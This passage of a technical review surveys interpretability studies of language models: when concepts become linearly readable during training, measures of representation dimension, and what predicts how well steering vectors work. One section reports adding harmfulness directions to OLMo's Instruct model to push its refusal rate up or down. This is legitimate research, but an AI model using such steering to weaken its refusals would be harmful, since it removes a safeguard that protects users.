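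They compared readability with behaviour for subject–verb agreement, the rule that makes "the key to the cabinets is" correct and "are" wrong. In Pythia-410M, selectivity rose fastest around step 297, and the model's preference for grammatical sentences around step 1,414. Agreement was apparently readable well before the model made much use of it.

The gap between the rise in probe accuracy and the change in behaviour may be smaller than it looks. Every sentence in the probing data has at least one noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, so a plural noun just before the verb is a clue that the verb will be singular. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb reached 84.7% accuracy. The probe surpassed this when it rose to 93% after roughly 1,000 steps, much closer to the change in behaviour. The control task corrects for memorising random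 labels but not for this regularity in the sentences.

A probe can also recover information from a model's activations after the model's output has moved away from it. Pythia-1B's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 and then diverged from them, but a probe could still recover word frequency from the activations.

### An AUROC of 0.9 before learning

Harmfulness is the clearest example of a concept that seems separable before training. In an exploratory report, researchers tracked it in OLMo 3 7B across 39 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the final Instruct model, which was further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at first, then 10,000, then 100,000, so the researchers can date early changes more precisely than late ones.

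The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and covered seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For each category, the researchers used 1,000 prompts to compute a difference-of-means direction and up to 150 others to test it. They measured everything at layer 15, where the general harmfulness direction had the highest AUROC in the Instruct model.

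On fresh prompts from the same two datasets, AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation. An untrained network has no concept of harm, so the researchers suspected that the directions reflected telltale words. They then tested the same directions on prompts where those words, or other differences between the datasets, were less useful.

| Test prompts | AUROC in early checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Fresh prompts from BeaverTails and Alpaca | About 0.9 |
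| The same prompts, reworded by a language model | About 0.6–0.8 for some categories; near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | Still unexpectedly high at some checkpoints |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same structure | Near chance at initialisation, then rising roughly as expected |
| The same harmful prompts, with the harmless versions paraphrased | High again at some checkpoints |

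An earlier research group had made the matched prompts by replacing the harmful content and keeping the rest of each request. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial might become one for a cake-making tutorial. The two have the same format and similar length, so little distinguishes them in an untrained network. When the harmless versions also had new phrasing and sentence structure, early AUROC rose again. The directions had therefore depended on sentence form as well as vocabulary.

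Rewording may have introduced new cues. The instructions for harmful prompts suggested academic language or obscure slang, while those for harmless prompts suggested formal or technical language. A remaining difference in style could help explain why scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum in an untrained network.

The rise on matched prompts is the best evidence in this study that training made harmfulness more separable. Part of that rise could come from the model learning that "bomb" and "explosive" have similar meanings, without learning any general concept of harm. But this would still be learned, since nothing in an untrained network would make the vectors for related words similar.

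In the original test, the curves for all seven categories were almost identical. She and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotions became steerable at different times. The original researchers interpret the similarity between categories as a sign of general changes in the model's activations, and the average harmless activation did shift at the same checkpoints as the harmful ones. The design could also produce some of the similarity, because all seven directions subtract an average over Alpaca prompts and therefore include whatever distinguishes BeaverTails from Alpaca, regardless of the category.

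The spread within each class also shrank by orders of magnitude during training, mostly early on, which by itself would make the classes easier to separate. But the distance between the class means shrank early in training too. Reporting $d'$ at each checkpoint would show which shrank faster.

The researchers also randomised the labels of the training prompts twenty times. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, but single runs varied much more at late checkpoints than at early ones. This is because a random split is rarely perfectly even. If 520 of the 1,000 prompts labelled "harmful" are really harmful, and so are 480 of the 1,000 labelled "harmless", the resulting direction contains 4% of the true difference of means. At a late checkpoint where that difference is much larger than the other variation, 4% may be enough to produce a high AUROC. A split that is uneven the other way reverses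 the direction and produces a very low AUROC.

For a truth direction computed from true and false statements about cities, AUROC did not start near the maximum but rose during pretraining. The researchers think this reflects the datasets more than the concepts. The same words can appear in both true and false statements about where cities are, so the label is harder to predict from individual words.

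### Steering a finished model with directions from earlier checkpoints

The same study used directions from six checkpoints to steer the final Instruct model. The researchers added each direction at layer 15 with multipliers from −2 to 2, both at its original length and rescaled relative to the activations. A language model classified the replies to a mix of harmful and harmless questions as refusals, normal answers or incoherent. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of the questions. Adding the harmfulness direction should make it refuse more, because it would treat the questions as more harmful.

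At their original length, directions from the earliest checkpoints made the replies incoherent, and rescaling them did not make them steer the model reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onward modestly shifted the refusal rate the expected way, and directions from after pretraining worked best. Pushing towards harmfulness sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything, but pushing away from it reduced refusals only slightly. The refusal rate started at 31%, so it had more room to rise than to fall, though the researchers also point out that harmfulness is only one influence on refusal.

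The researchers always steered the same finished model, so their test cannot show whether OLMo became steerable at around step 100,000 or at some other point in training. A direction from an early checkpoint could fail to steer the finished model because the checkpoint did not yet represent harmfulness in a useful way, or because later training moved the direction that represented it.

There is some evidence that the directions moved. Those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated harmful from harmless prompts throughout pretraining, but less well once the model had learned to follow instructions. Directions from about step 80,000 onward separated them well in both periods. (These AUROC tests used the original datasets, so wording and format may have inflated the scores.) An early direction might therefore have steered its own checkpoint but failed to steer the Instruct model. Testing this would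 require adding each direction to the checkpoint it came from. Refusal would be a poor measure for that test because early checkpoints do not answer questions reliably. A logit difference between two possible continuations would be easier to compare across checkpoints.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, had earlier used the same approach on Amber, the second model in She and colleagues' study. For each of five concepts (truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness), they fitted a linear probe to every layer of all 360 checkpoints, which made 11,520 probes per concept. Accuracy on fresh examples rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. They concluded that models represent these concepts linearly from an early stage.

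Without an untrained baseline, it is hard to say how much of the probe's accuracy comes from training the network. In the robustness data, for example, the label records whether someone has randomly changed the case of 5% of the letters in a sentence. These changes alter the tokens, so even an untrained network might give a probe enough information to detect them.

Difference-of-means vectors from a checkpoint halfway through Amber's pretraining can steer AmberChat, a version of Amber fine-tuned for conversation. Adding the truthfulness vector raised the share of answers rated truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 39% to 73%. A vector from AmberChat itself raised it to 70%. For fairness, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.0% with the halfway vector and to 58.3% with AmberChat's own. However, the truthfulness vector lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad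 test of knowledge, by three percentage points, and also reduced scores on fairness and robustness.

A vector from halfway through pretraining can thus work about as well as one from the finished model. In OLMo, by contrast, the later directions were clearly better. This may be because the OLMo test measured refusal, which the model learned mainly after pretraining, while Qian and colleagues measured truthfulness and fairness.

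Qian and colleagues also took vectors from checkpoints at various stages of training and reported a "relatively strong linear correlation" between a checkpoint's probe accuracy and how well its vector steered AmberChat. This is an early form of the link that She and colleagues later proposed. But later checkpoints were also closer to AmberChat in their parameters, so their vectors might have transferred better for that reason alone. As with OLMo, the experiment shows when a checkpoint can supply a useful vector for the finished model, but not when the checkpoint itself became steerable.

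### Which parts of an activation affect the output

Neither probes nor borrowed steering vectors show whether a checkpoint uses the information in its own activations. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* by removing parts of an activation and running the rest of the network. They studied seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B, at eight checkpoints each.

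They first used standard methods, such as singular value decomposition, to split the activations into components. They then gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, penalized the total weight, and rebuilt the activations from the weighted components. Finally, they put the rebuilt activations back into the network and measured how much the prediction changed. The components are mathematical units and don't have to correspond to human concepts such as anger.

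The method kept a median of 73% of the available weight when the aim was to reproduce the activations accurately, but only 6.6% when the aim was to preserve the model's predictions. Under the second aim, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, and the squared error of the rebuilt activations was 96% of what one would get by replacing every activation with the average. Most of the variation in the activations therefore had little effect on these predictions.

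The researchers explain this with an approximation for small changes. If $R$ is the average squared error in the rebuilt activation, the change in the output is about

$$Q = \tfrac12\,\bar\lambda\,R,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ measures how sensitive the rest of the network is to errors in those particular directions. A large error matters little if $\bar\lambda$ is small, and a small error can matter a great deal if $\bar\lambda$ is large. A probe measures neither quantity, so it can find a concept in directions that barely affect the output.

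Bernas and colleagues also fitted a linear map from each layer to the model's output stage, to see how much of an activation such a readout would need. Preserving the readout's predictions took 83.4% of the weight, far more than preserving the network's own predictions. Readable information was apparently spread much more widely than the information the network used. The size of the difference is uncertain because they applied the same penalty to every objective, even though the error measures have different scales.

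Removing components changed the output more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 1.00, but less in EuroBERT-210M, a model that fills in missing words. Despite the paper's title, these results do not show when any concept emerged. The researchers did not follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next, and they say that their curves should not be interpreted as onset times.

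The paper also doesn't test linear separability or steering, but its method suggests a way to study both in the same checkpoint. An experimenter could compute a direction for anger, measure $d'$ on matched prompts, and check how sensitive the later layers are to a small push along that direction. If $d'$ rose long before the sensitivity did, there would be a period in which a probe could detect anger but steering had little effect, as already happens in some layers of finished models. If steering began to work only when the sensitivity rose, that would be evidence that changes in the later layers explain steerability better than separability does.

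## Measuring dimension: does training make representations low-dimensional?

Taken literally, "low-dimensional" adds nothing to She and colleagues' claim that concepts become linearly separable. Any two linearly separable classes can be separated in one dimension by projecting every activation onto the line perpendicular to the separating boundary. The term adds something only if training also makes the activations vary in fewer directions, and whether it does depends on the measure, the layer and the text.

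### Four measures of dimension

PCA gives the variance $\lambda_i$ of the activations along each principal direction. Dividing each variance by the total gives its share, $p_i$. Three common measures are

$$\text{first share} = p_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

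A high first share means one direction dominates. The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal $k$ when $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none. When the variances are unequal, the measures can differ widely.

| Variances | First share | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 80% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 40% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 in one direction, 1 in each of 1,000 others | 50% | 4.0 | 63 |

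In the last row, the thousand small directions together hold half the variance. The participation ratio squares the variances, so these directions barely affect it, but they raise the effective rank to 63.

Intrinsic dimension needs a different method, because the surface on which the activations lie may be curved. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator takes each activation, finds the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If the points have roughly constant density nearby, it follows that

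$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad\text{which gives the estimate}\qquad \hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

for $N$ activations. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. On a plane it is 1.41 times as far, and in ten dimensions only 1.07 times.

Given enough points, this estimator would return about 3 for both three-direction clouds in the table, because each fills a three-dimensional region, even though one is much more stretched than the other.

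### Effective rank falls, rises and falls again

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank during the pretraining of two OLMo-2 models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and of Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For the main measurements, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the final layer's activation at the last token of each passage.

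The models' prediction error fell almost steadily, but effective rank changed direction twice. It first collapsed, while the learning rate was still rising to its maximum and OLMo-2-7B was producing repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold before shrinking again. (OLMo-2-7B also showed signs of another expansion late in training.) The researchers found the same sequence in intermediate layers and when they changed the number of passages, their length or the dataset.

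To find out what the models were learning, the researchers compared Pythia's predictions with token counts from its training data. For each prediction, they found the longest stretch of preceding text that also appeared in the training data and counted which tokens followed it there. Pythia's agreement with these counts rose during the expansion and peaked towards its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the later compression, but accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both phases. Models therefore don't always need a falling dimension to improve.

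The researchers also tested whether the models depended mainly on the directions with the most variance. Keeping only the top ten principal directions reduced accuracy on SciQ from 84–97% to 16–23%, no better than guessing among four options. Keeping the top fifty gave only 31–33%. Removing the top ten changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Even after compression, the information needed for these questions lay mostly outside the dominant directions.

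Li and colleagues reproduced the whole sequence in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. The tokens had unequal frequencies and outnumbered the dimensions. Frequent tokens separated from one another first. The representation then expanded, which made predictions of frequent tokens more confident. Rare tokens separated last, and because there were no spare dimensions, the model had to reuse existing directions. Each direction grew in proportion to its current strength, as in Saxe and colleagues' equations, so the strongest direction grew fastest and effective rank fell.

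The compression disappeared when the researchers made all tokens equally common or gave the model about as many dimensions as tokens. It also disappeared when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error. This may explain why training adds dimensions but never later compresses the representations in Karkada and colleagues' word2vec calculation, which reduces training to factorising a matrix.

The rare tokens in this model are the closest match to She and colleagues' proposal, because they became separable while effective rank was falling. The frequent tokens separated much earlier, before the representation expanded, so distinctions can form in different phases of the same training run.

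Training after pretraining also changes dimension. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, and during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The brief fine-tuning that She and colleagues gave each Crystal checkpoint may therefore have changed its dimension.

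### Concepts become readable where dimension is highest

Intrinsic dimension can change in the opposite direction to effective rank. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension from 20-token passages in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They also examined checkpoints of one of these models, Pythia-6.9B, and found that its intrinsic dimension rose in every layer during training. Li and colleagues found that effective rank in the same model fell late in training.

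Both results can be right. Suppose the variances change from 4, 3, 3 to 8, 1, 1, 0.5. Effective rank falls from 3.0 to 2.2 because the first direction now dominates, but intrinsic dimension rises from 3 to 4 because there is a new direction. (The two studies also used passages of different lengths, so their results are not directly comparable.)

In the finished models, intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, although each activation has 4,096 coordinates. It rose to a peak in the middle layers, roughly between layers 7 and 20 of 32 in four of the models, and then declined. An untrained network had no such peak, and shuffling the words of the text made the peak much smaller. The peak therefore seems to reflect something the models learned about language.

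Cheng and colleagues then trained classifiers on every layer. In the layers around the peak, the classifiers got worse at recovering a sentence's length or whether it contained a particular word. But they came close to their best accuracy at telling whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense and whether it described events in a plausible order. Those classifiers were nonlinear. The classifiers for sentiment and toxicity were linear, and their accuracy levelled off within the peak and stayed high in later layers, where dimension was lower.

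Sentiment and toxicity became linearly readable in the layers where intrinsic dimension was highest, and they remained readable in later layers, where it was lower. This counts against the idea that concepts need a low-dimensional representation to be linearly separable. However, the evidence comes from comparing layers, and dimension might matter differently during training.

A layer's role in processing can also change during training. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* reports that an early "composition" phase of processing takes up fewer layers as training continues. A fixed layer can therefore be in this phase at one checkpoint and past it at a later one. If such phases shifted relative to She and colleagues' layer 28, that layer's geometry could have changed even though the model as a whole still went through the same phases.

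Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They measured the intrinsic dimension of both the residual stream and the updates that each layer's feed-forward part adds to it. It mostly lay between 5 and 37, although each activation had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The dimension of the updates rose to a clear peak and then fell, while the residual stream's dimension changed more gradually. They also passed each layer's activation through the unembedding to see whether it already favoured the right answer. On a set of science and mathematics questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after this dimension peak.

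Representations might therefore compress as a model commits to an answer. But lower dimension in the final layer only weakly predicted higher accuracy among the LLaMA models, and the correlation disappeared among models that did better than the baseline. Joshi and colleagues treat the link as correlational and call the estimates noisy.

The studies agree that intrinsic dimension is small. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimates it at 1% to 3% of the number of coordinates in six smaller models, which would be about 8 to 23 for an activation with 768 coordinates. However, Mabrok describes an hourglass pattern across layers, with the lowest dimension in the middle, where the other two studies found a peak.

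### Sample size, noise and prompt templates

PCA on too few activations makes them look lower-dimensional than they are. Suppose activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, so that the true participation ratio is 4,096. With $n$ samples, the computed value is about

$$\frac{4096\,n}{4096+n},$$

which is 241 for 256 samples and still only about 3,200 for 15,000. Real activations vary much less evenly, so the error is usually smaller. Even so, Li and colleagues say that their measures need about 10,000 samples. She and colleagues' experiments used 256 pairs of prompts, which is enough to compare one component with the next few but not to measure the dimension of a model's activations.

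A few activations with very large norms can also make the data look low-dimensional, because a single direction then holds most of the variance. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded tokens with such activations before computing participation ratios in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*.

For intrinsic dimension, noise usually has the opposite effect. For example, points along a line that are each shifted slightly at random form a thin wire. The data look three-dimensional when neighbouring points are closer together than the wire is thick, and one-dimensional when they are farther apart. Collecting more samples brings neighbours closer together, so it can raise the estimate without any change in the model. At very long distances, bends in the wire distort the estimate instead.

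Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by using GRIDE, an estimator that can compare more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. They tried several distances and picked one around which the estimate stayed roughly constant.

The measured dimension also depends on the words at the end of the passages. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared activations at nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 samples of each. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in almost every layer. When they then used 25 different words from each class, with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

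The reversal happens because activations for the same word cluster together. Suppose there are $N$ samples of $n$ different words, so that each word has $N/n$ samples, and the estimator looks as far as the $k$-th neighbour. If $k$ is smaller than $N/n$, all the neighbours can be samples of the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's activation varies with context. If $k$ is larger, some neighbours must be other words, and the estimate starts to describe how the words are arranged relative to one another. The switch comes at

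$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

With 10,000 samples and $k = 128$, this is 78 words. The original comparison had more than 2,600 nouns but only about 43 prepositions. A typical noun had about four samples, so nearly all its neighbours were other nouns. A typical preposition had more than 200, so its neighbours could all be the same preposition. The two estimates therefore measured different things, and their difference reflected the number of samples per word more than the part of speech.

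Osman and colleagues found the switch where the formula predicts it in eight models and with a second estimator. The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, which suggests it is real. But datasets near the switch also had a second, sharper peak in the late layers. That peak was an artefact, so the smaller late peak that Cheng and colleagues saw in all five of their models may be one too. Osman and colleagues also cite Schulte and Rügamer, who concluded that common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations at all.

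Prompts that share a template may all end in the same token. An intrinsic dimension estimated from that token's activations describes only how they vary within the template. Low values for multiple-choice questions therefore don't show that the model's activations for language in general are equally low-dimensional.

Keeping the prompts fixed makes checkpoints easier to compare, but an estimate could still switch from describing single words to describing the whole vocabulary if training changes how tightly activations for the same word cluster. Osman and colleagues suggest checking what share of each activation's neighbours are samples of the same word. Doing this at every checkpoint would reveal such a switch.

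### All text, one document or one contrast

The studies of training measured the dimension of different things.

| Study | What they compared | Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Passages of web text | Effective rank | Falls, rises, then falls |
| Cheng and colleagues | Short passages of general text | Intrinsic dimension | Rises |
| Song and colleagues | Tokens within one document | Participation ratio | Falls, then rises |
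| She and colleagues | Differences between paired emotion prompts | First share | Rises |

A rising first share means the paired differences are becoming lower-dimensional, which can happen while the model's activations as a whole become higher-dimensional. Suppose that at an early checkpoint, activations for general text vary equally in 100 directions, and the differences between angry and calm prompts vary equally in 10. The participation ratio is then 100 for general text and 10 for the differences, and the first share of the differences is 10%.

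At a later checkpoint, general text varies equally in 200 directions. The differences still involve 10 directions, but their average square is now 9 in one and 1 in each of the others. The participation ratio for general text has doubled to 200, while the ratio for the differences has fallen to 3.6 and their first component's share has risen to 50%. Anger hardly affects the ratio for general text, because few of its passages are angry. The growing first component that She and colleagues observed in Crystal could therefore occur whether the model's overall dimension is rising, falling or constant.

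A set of prompts can also have a low dimension just because the prompts are alike. Joshi and colleagues found that adding worked examples to a prompt lowered intrinsic dimension in the final layer. The model's parameters did not change, so the decrease came from the prompts and how the model processed them.

Song and colleagues measured separation and dimension side by side. For each of 96 long documents, they computed the participation ratio of its tokens' activations. They also computed how far the document's average activation lay from that of the other documents, relative to the variation within it:

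$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the averages and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances within the document. In eight trained models, $u$ rose quickly through the early layers and slowly after that. The participation ratio changed little and ended up at around 117, in activations with 1,536 to 5,120 coordinates. The documents became easier to tell apart without the activations within each one becoming much lower-dimensional.

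The researchers also replaced the weights inside the layers of trained models with random numbers. When these numbers were small, most of the networks moved towards a high $u$ and a low participation ratio with each layer. This meant that documents were easy to tell apart and each one varied in few directions. Low dimension and good separation can therefore occur together without training, so finding both at a late checkpoint would not show that training had organised a concept.

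### Fewer dimensions can make a direction easier to find

Dimension could still affect steering by changing how accurately researchers can estimate the steering vector. A difference of means computed from few prompts picks up noise from every direction in which the activations vary, so it becomes less accurate as the number of those directions grows.

Suppose two classes lie $D$ standard deviations apart along one direction, the activations vary equally in $d$ directions, and there are $n$ prompts per class. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

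$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2d/n}}.$$

With $D = 2$ and $n = 256$, the cosine is 0.33 when $d = 4096$ and 0.91 when $d = 100$. With the smaller $d$, the separation index along the estimated direction on fresh prompts rises from 0.67 to 1.8, although the true separation is 2 in both cases. A steering vector of fixed length would also push almost three times as far along the concept's true direction. Compression would make the concept look more separable and steer better, even though its position in the model had not changed.

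*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related trade-off. In its model, PCA on unlabelled data selects a limited number of directions, and a linear regression then learns a task from labelled examples using only those directions. When unlabelled data are plentiful and labelled examples are scarce, keeping very few directions gives the best predictions on new data. When unlabelled data are limited, keeping more works better, because the top few directions PCA finds may miss part of the signal. Reducing dimension therefore helps only if the remaining directions contain the information needed for the task.

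This explanation is easy to test by recomputing the steering vectors for Crystal's early checkpoints from many more prompts, which should have the same effect as fewer dimensions. In the example with 4,096 directions, 10,000 prompts per class would also raise the cosine to 0.91. If the early checkpoints became steerable with the new vectors, the concept was already usable and the original vectors were too noisy. If steering still failed, noise from too few prompts probably doesn't explain the late onset.

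## Comparisons across concepts: do better-separated concepts steer better?

In a single finished model, some concepts are easier to steer than others. If separability explains steerability, better-separated concepts should be easier to steer. Comparing concepts at the same point in training avoids a problem with following one concept across checkpoints, where separability and steerability could correlate just because both grow over time.

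### A ranking that two models share

In 2024, Tan and colleagues compared 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model had written most of them to test an assistant's personality and attitudes, such as whether it accepts changes to its goals. The researchers computed a steering vector for each set in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and tested it on questions they had held back.

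Steerability varied widely between sets and between questions in the same set. In sets where the typical effect was large, the effects on individual questions tended to form one broad cluster. In sets where the typical effect was small, they often formed two clusters, and in some sets one of these lay below zero, meaning steering made the intended answer less likely. In several sets, this happened for almost half the questions.

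Answer letters accounted for part of this variation. Although the researchers had balanced the letters, some vectors worked much better when the intended answer was A, and others when it was B. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not remove this difference, because the correction changes where the model starts, not how it responds to steering.

The sets nevertheless ranked similarly by steerability in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The rankings also stayed fairly similar when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability with and without these instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model.

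However, the datasets differ in wording and format as well as concept, and some of their questions may test the concept poorly. Two models could rank the datasets similarly because both represent some concepts more clearly, or because some datasets test their concept more consistently. Writing several independent datasets for each concept would help distinguish these explanations. The conclusion also rests on two models and one steering method. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models and found that their effectiveness varied substantially and that many models showed no improvement.

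### Agreement between pairs

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the activations that would predict the ranking. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, again at layer 13, on 36 datasets from the same collection. They computed each steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, mostly with a multiplier of 1. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

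One of their predictors is directional agreement. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations for question $i$, directional agreement is the average cosine between these differences and their mean, the steering vector $s$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot s}{|\Delta_i|\,|s|}.$$

If all the differences have the same length $L$, this equals $|s|/L$, because the average of $\Delta_i\cdot s$ is $|s|^2$. Differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel, so the steering vector is short.

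Suppose each difference has a part for the behaviour, which always points the same way, and a part for the letter, which reverses when the intended answer is A instead of B. If the letters are evenly split, the letter parts cancel when the differences are averaged into the steering vector. With a behaviour part of length 2 and a letter part of length 3.5, each difference is about 4 long, the steering vector is 2 long, and the agreement is 0.5. With parts of 1 and 3.9, each difference is still about 4 long, but the steering vector is only 1 long and the agreement is 0.25. Braun found similar ratios in real datasets. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

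The other predictor is $d'$ along the steering vector. In the most steerable datasets, the positive and negative activations formed two distinct clusters along this vector, while in the least steerable ones they overlapped heavily. Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and with the share of answers that moved the wrong way.

Directional agreement and $d'$ also correlated with each other, though they don't have to. Agreement compares the two activations for the same question, so whatever they share cancels out, while $d'$ pools the activations from all questions. If every pair differed by exactly 2 in the same direction, but the questions varied along that direction with a standard deviation of 10, agreement would be perfect and $d'$ would be only 0.2.

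These datasets test separability better than She and colleagues' emotion prompts do, because the two versions of a question differ only in the final letter. Since the letters are evenly split, consistent separation on new questions requires the model to combine the letter with the option it stands for.

### Longer vectors and other directions

The vectors for the most steerable datasets were also the longest. Their individual differences tended to be longer and cancelled less, so the vectors must have been at least twice as long as those for the least steerable datasets. Some of the larger average effect could come from steering with longer vectors.

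Vector length has less effect on the share of answers that move the wrong way. As long as the model responds roughly linearly, a longer vector moves each answer further without reversing its direction. Separation also predicts this share, so vector length probably doesn't explain all of the correlation between separation and steerability. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much it does explain.

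Braun also tested whether the pattern depends on measuring separation along the steering vector. For each dataset, Braun fitted linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression to 500 positive and 500 negative activations, then computed $d'$ along the resulting directions. In one less steerable dataset, the classes now barely overlapped, but $d'$ was still lower than in a highly steerable one. Braun concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever of these directions is used to measure it.

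This check is weaker than it looks because Braun fitted and scored the directions on the same 1,000 activations. With so few activations in 4,096 dimensions, the positive and negative ones could be separable by chance. There is even a direction along which all the positive activations share one value and all the negative ones share another. Since $d'$ would be infinite along that direction, any finite $d'$ from linear discriminant analysis depends partly on how the software constrains the fit. The $d'$ values from this analysis also had no significant correlation with $d'$ along the steering vector.

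Testing the classifiers on new questions would show whether the behaviours that steer poorly are linearly separable. So far, the evidence links steerability to separation along the steering vector, but it is unclear whether steerability depends on linear separability more generally.

### More agreement without better steering

Braun and colleagues also computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Some types added an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in one version of the prompt and discouraged it in the other. These additions increased directional agreement. For some prompt types, a vector computed from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full data in most datasets.

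Yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the others, and datasets that steered poorly with one type usually steered poorly with the rest. This is probably because adding similar text to every positive prompt shifts all their activations in a similar way. That makes the differences between positive and negative activations more alike, whether or not they capture the behaviour any better.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of agreement, because the model and the behaviour stay the same while agreement changes. It suggests that greater agreement is not enough to improve steering. However, all the tests used plain questions without instructions or examples, which Braun acknowledges may have favoured vectors from the plain prompts.

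### Thirty-eight datasets and six models

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of its 38 datasets, 26 test personality and attitudes, 5 test different kinds of truth (such as logical and fictional truth), and 7 test knowledge about safety. Bhattarai and Alhanai used half of each dataset to compute the steering vector and several measures of separation. They used the other half to measure steerability as a slope, as Tan and colleagues had done. They repeated this at different layers, so each data point is one dataset at one layer.

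Their best-known measure from outside this field is the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{|s|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-$ are the total variances within the positive and negative classes, summed over all coordinates. The separation index $d'$ counts only the variance along the steering vector, whereas this ratio counts the variance in every direction. If $d' = 4$ and the activations vary equally in 4,096 directions, the ratio is 16/8,192, or about 0.002. If they vary equally in only 100 directions, it is 0.08. A concept can therefore have a higher signal-to-noise ratio because its activations vary in fewer directions, even if the classes are no further apart along the steering vector.

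Manifold capacity is closer to the literal claim about linear separability in a low-dimensional space. Take the smallest convex region that contains all the positive activations, do the same for the negative ones, and project both regions onto randomly chosen directions. If $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of directions at which a flat boundary can still separate the two regions with high probability, the capacity is

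$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N_{\text{crit}}}.$$

A concept that needs 20 random directions has a capacity of 0.1. Capacity has a minimum above zero, because with enough dimensions a boundary can separate even randomly labelled points. By Cover's formula, 1,000 such points have an even chance of being separable in about 500 dimensions, which corresponds to a capacity of about 0.004.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured directional agreement and the intrinsic dimension of the paired differences. The table gives each measure's Pearson and rank correlations with steerability, in that order.

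| Measure | Range across the six models | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82; 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74; 0.72 | 0.74; 0.56 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82; 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.68; 0.71 | 0.65; 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76; 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.60; 0.67 | 0.47; 0.40 |
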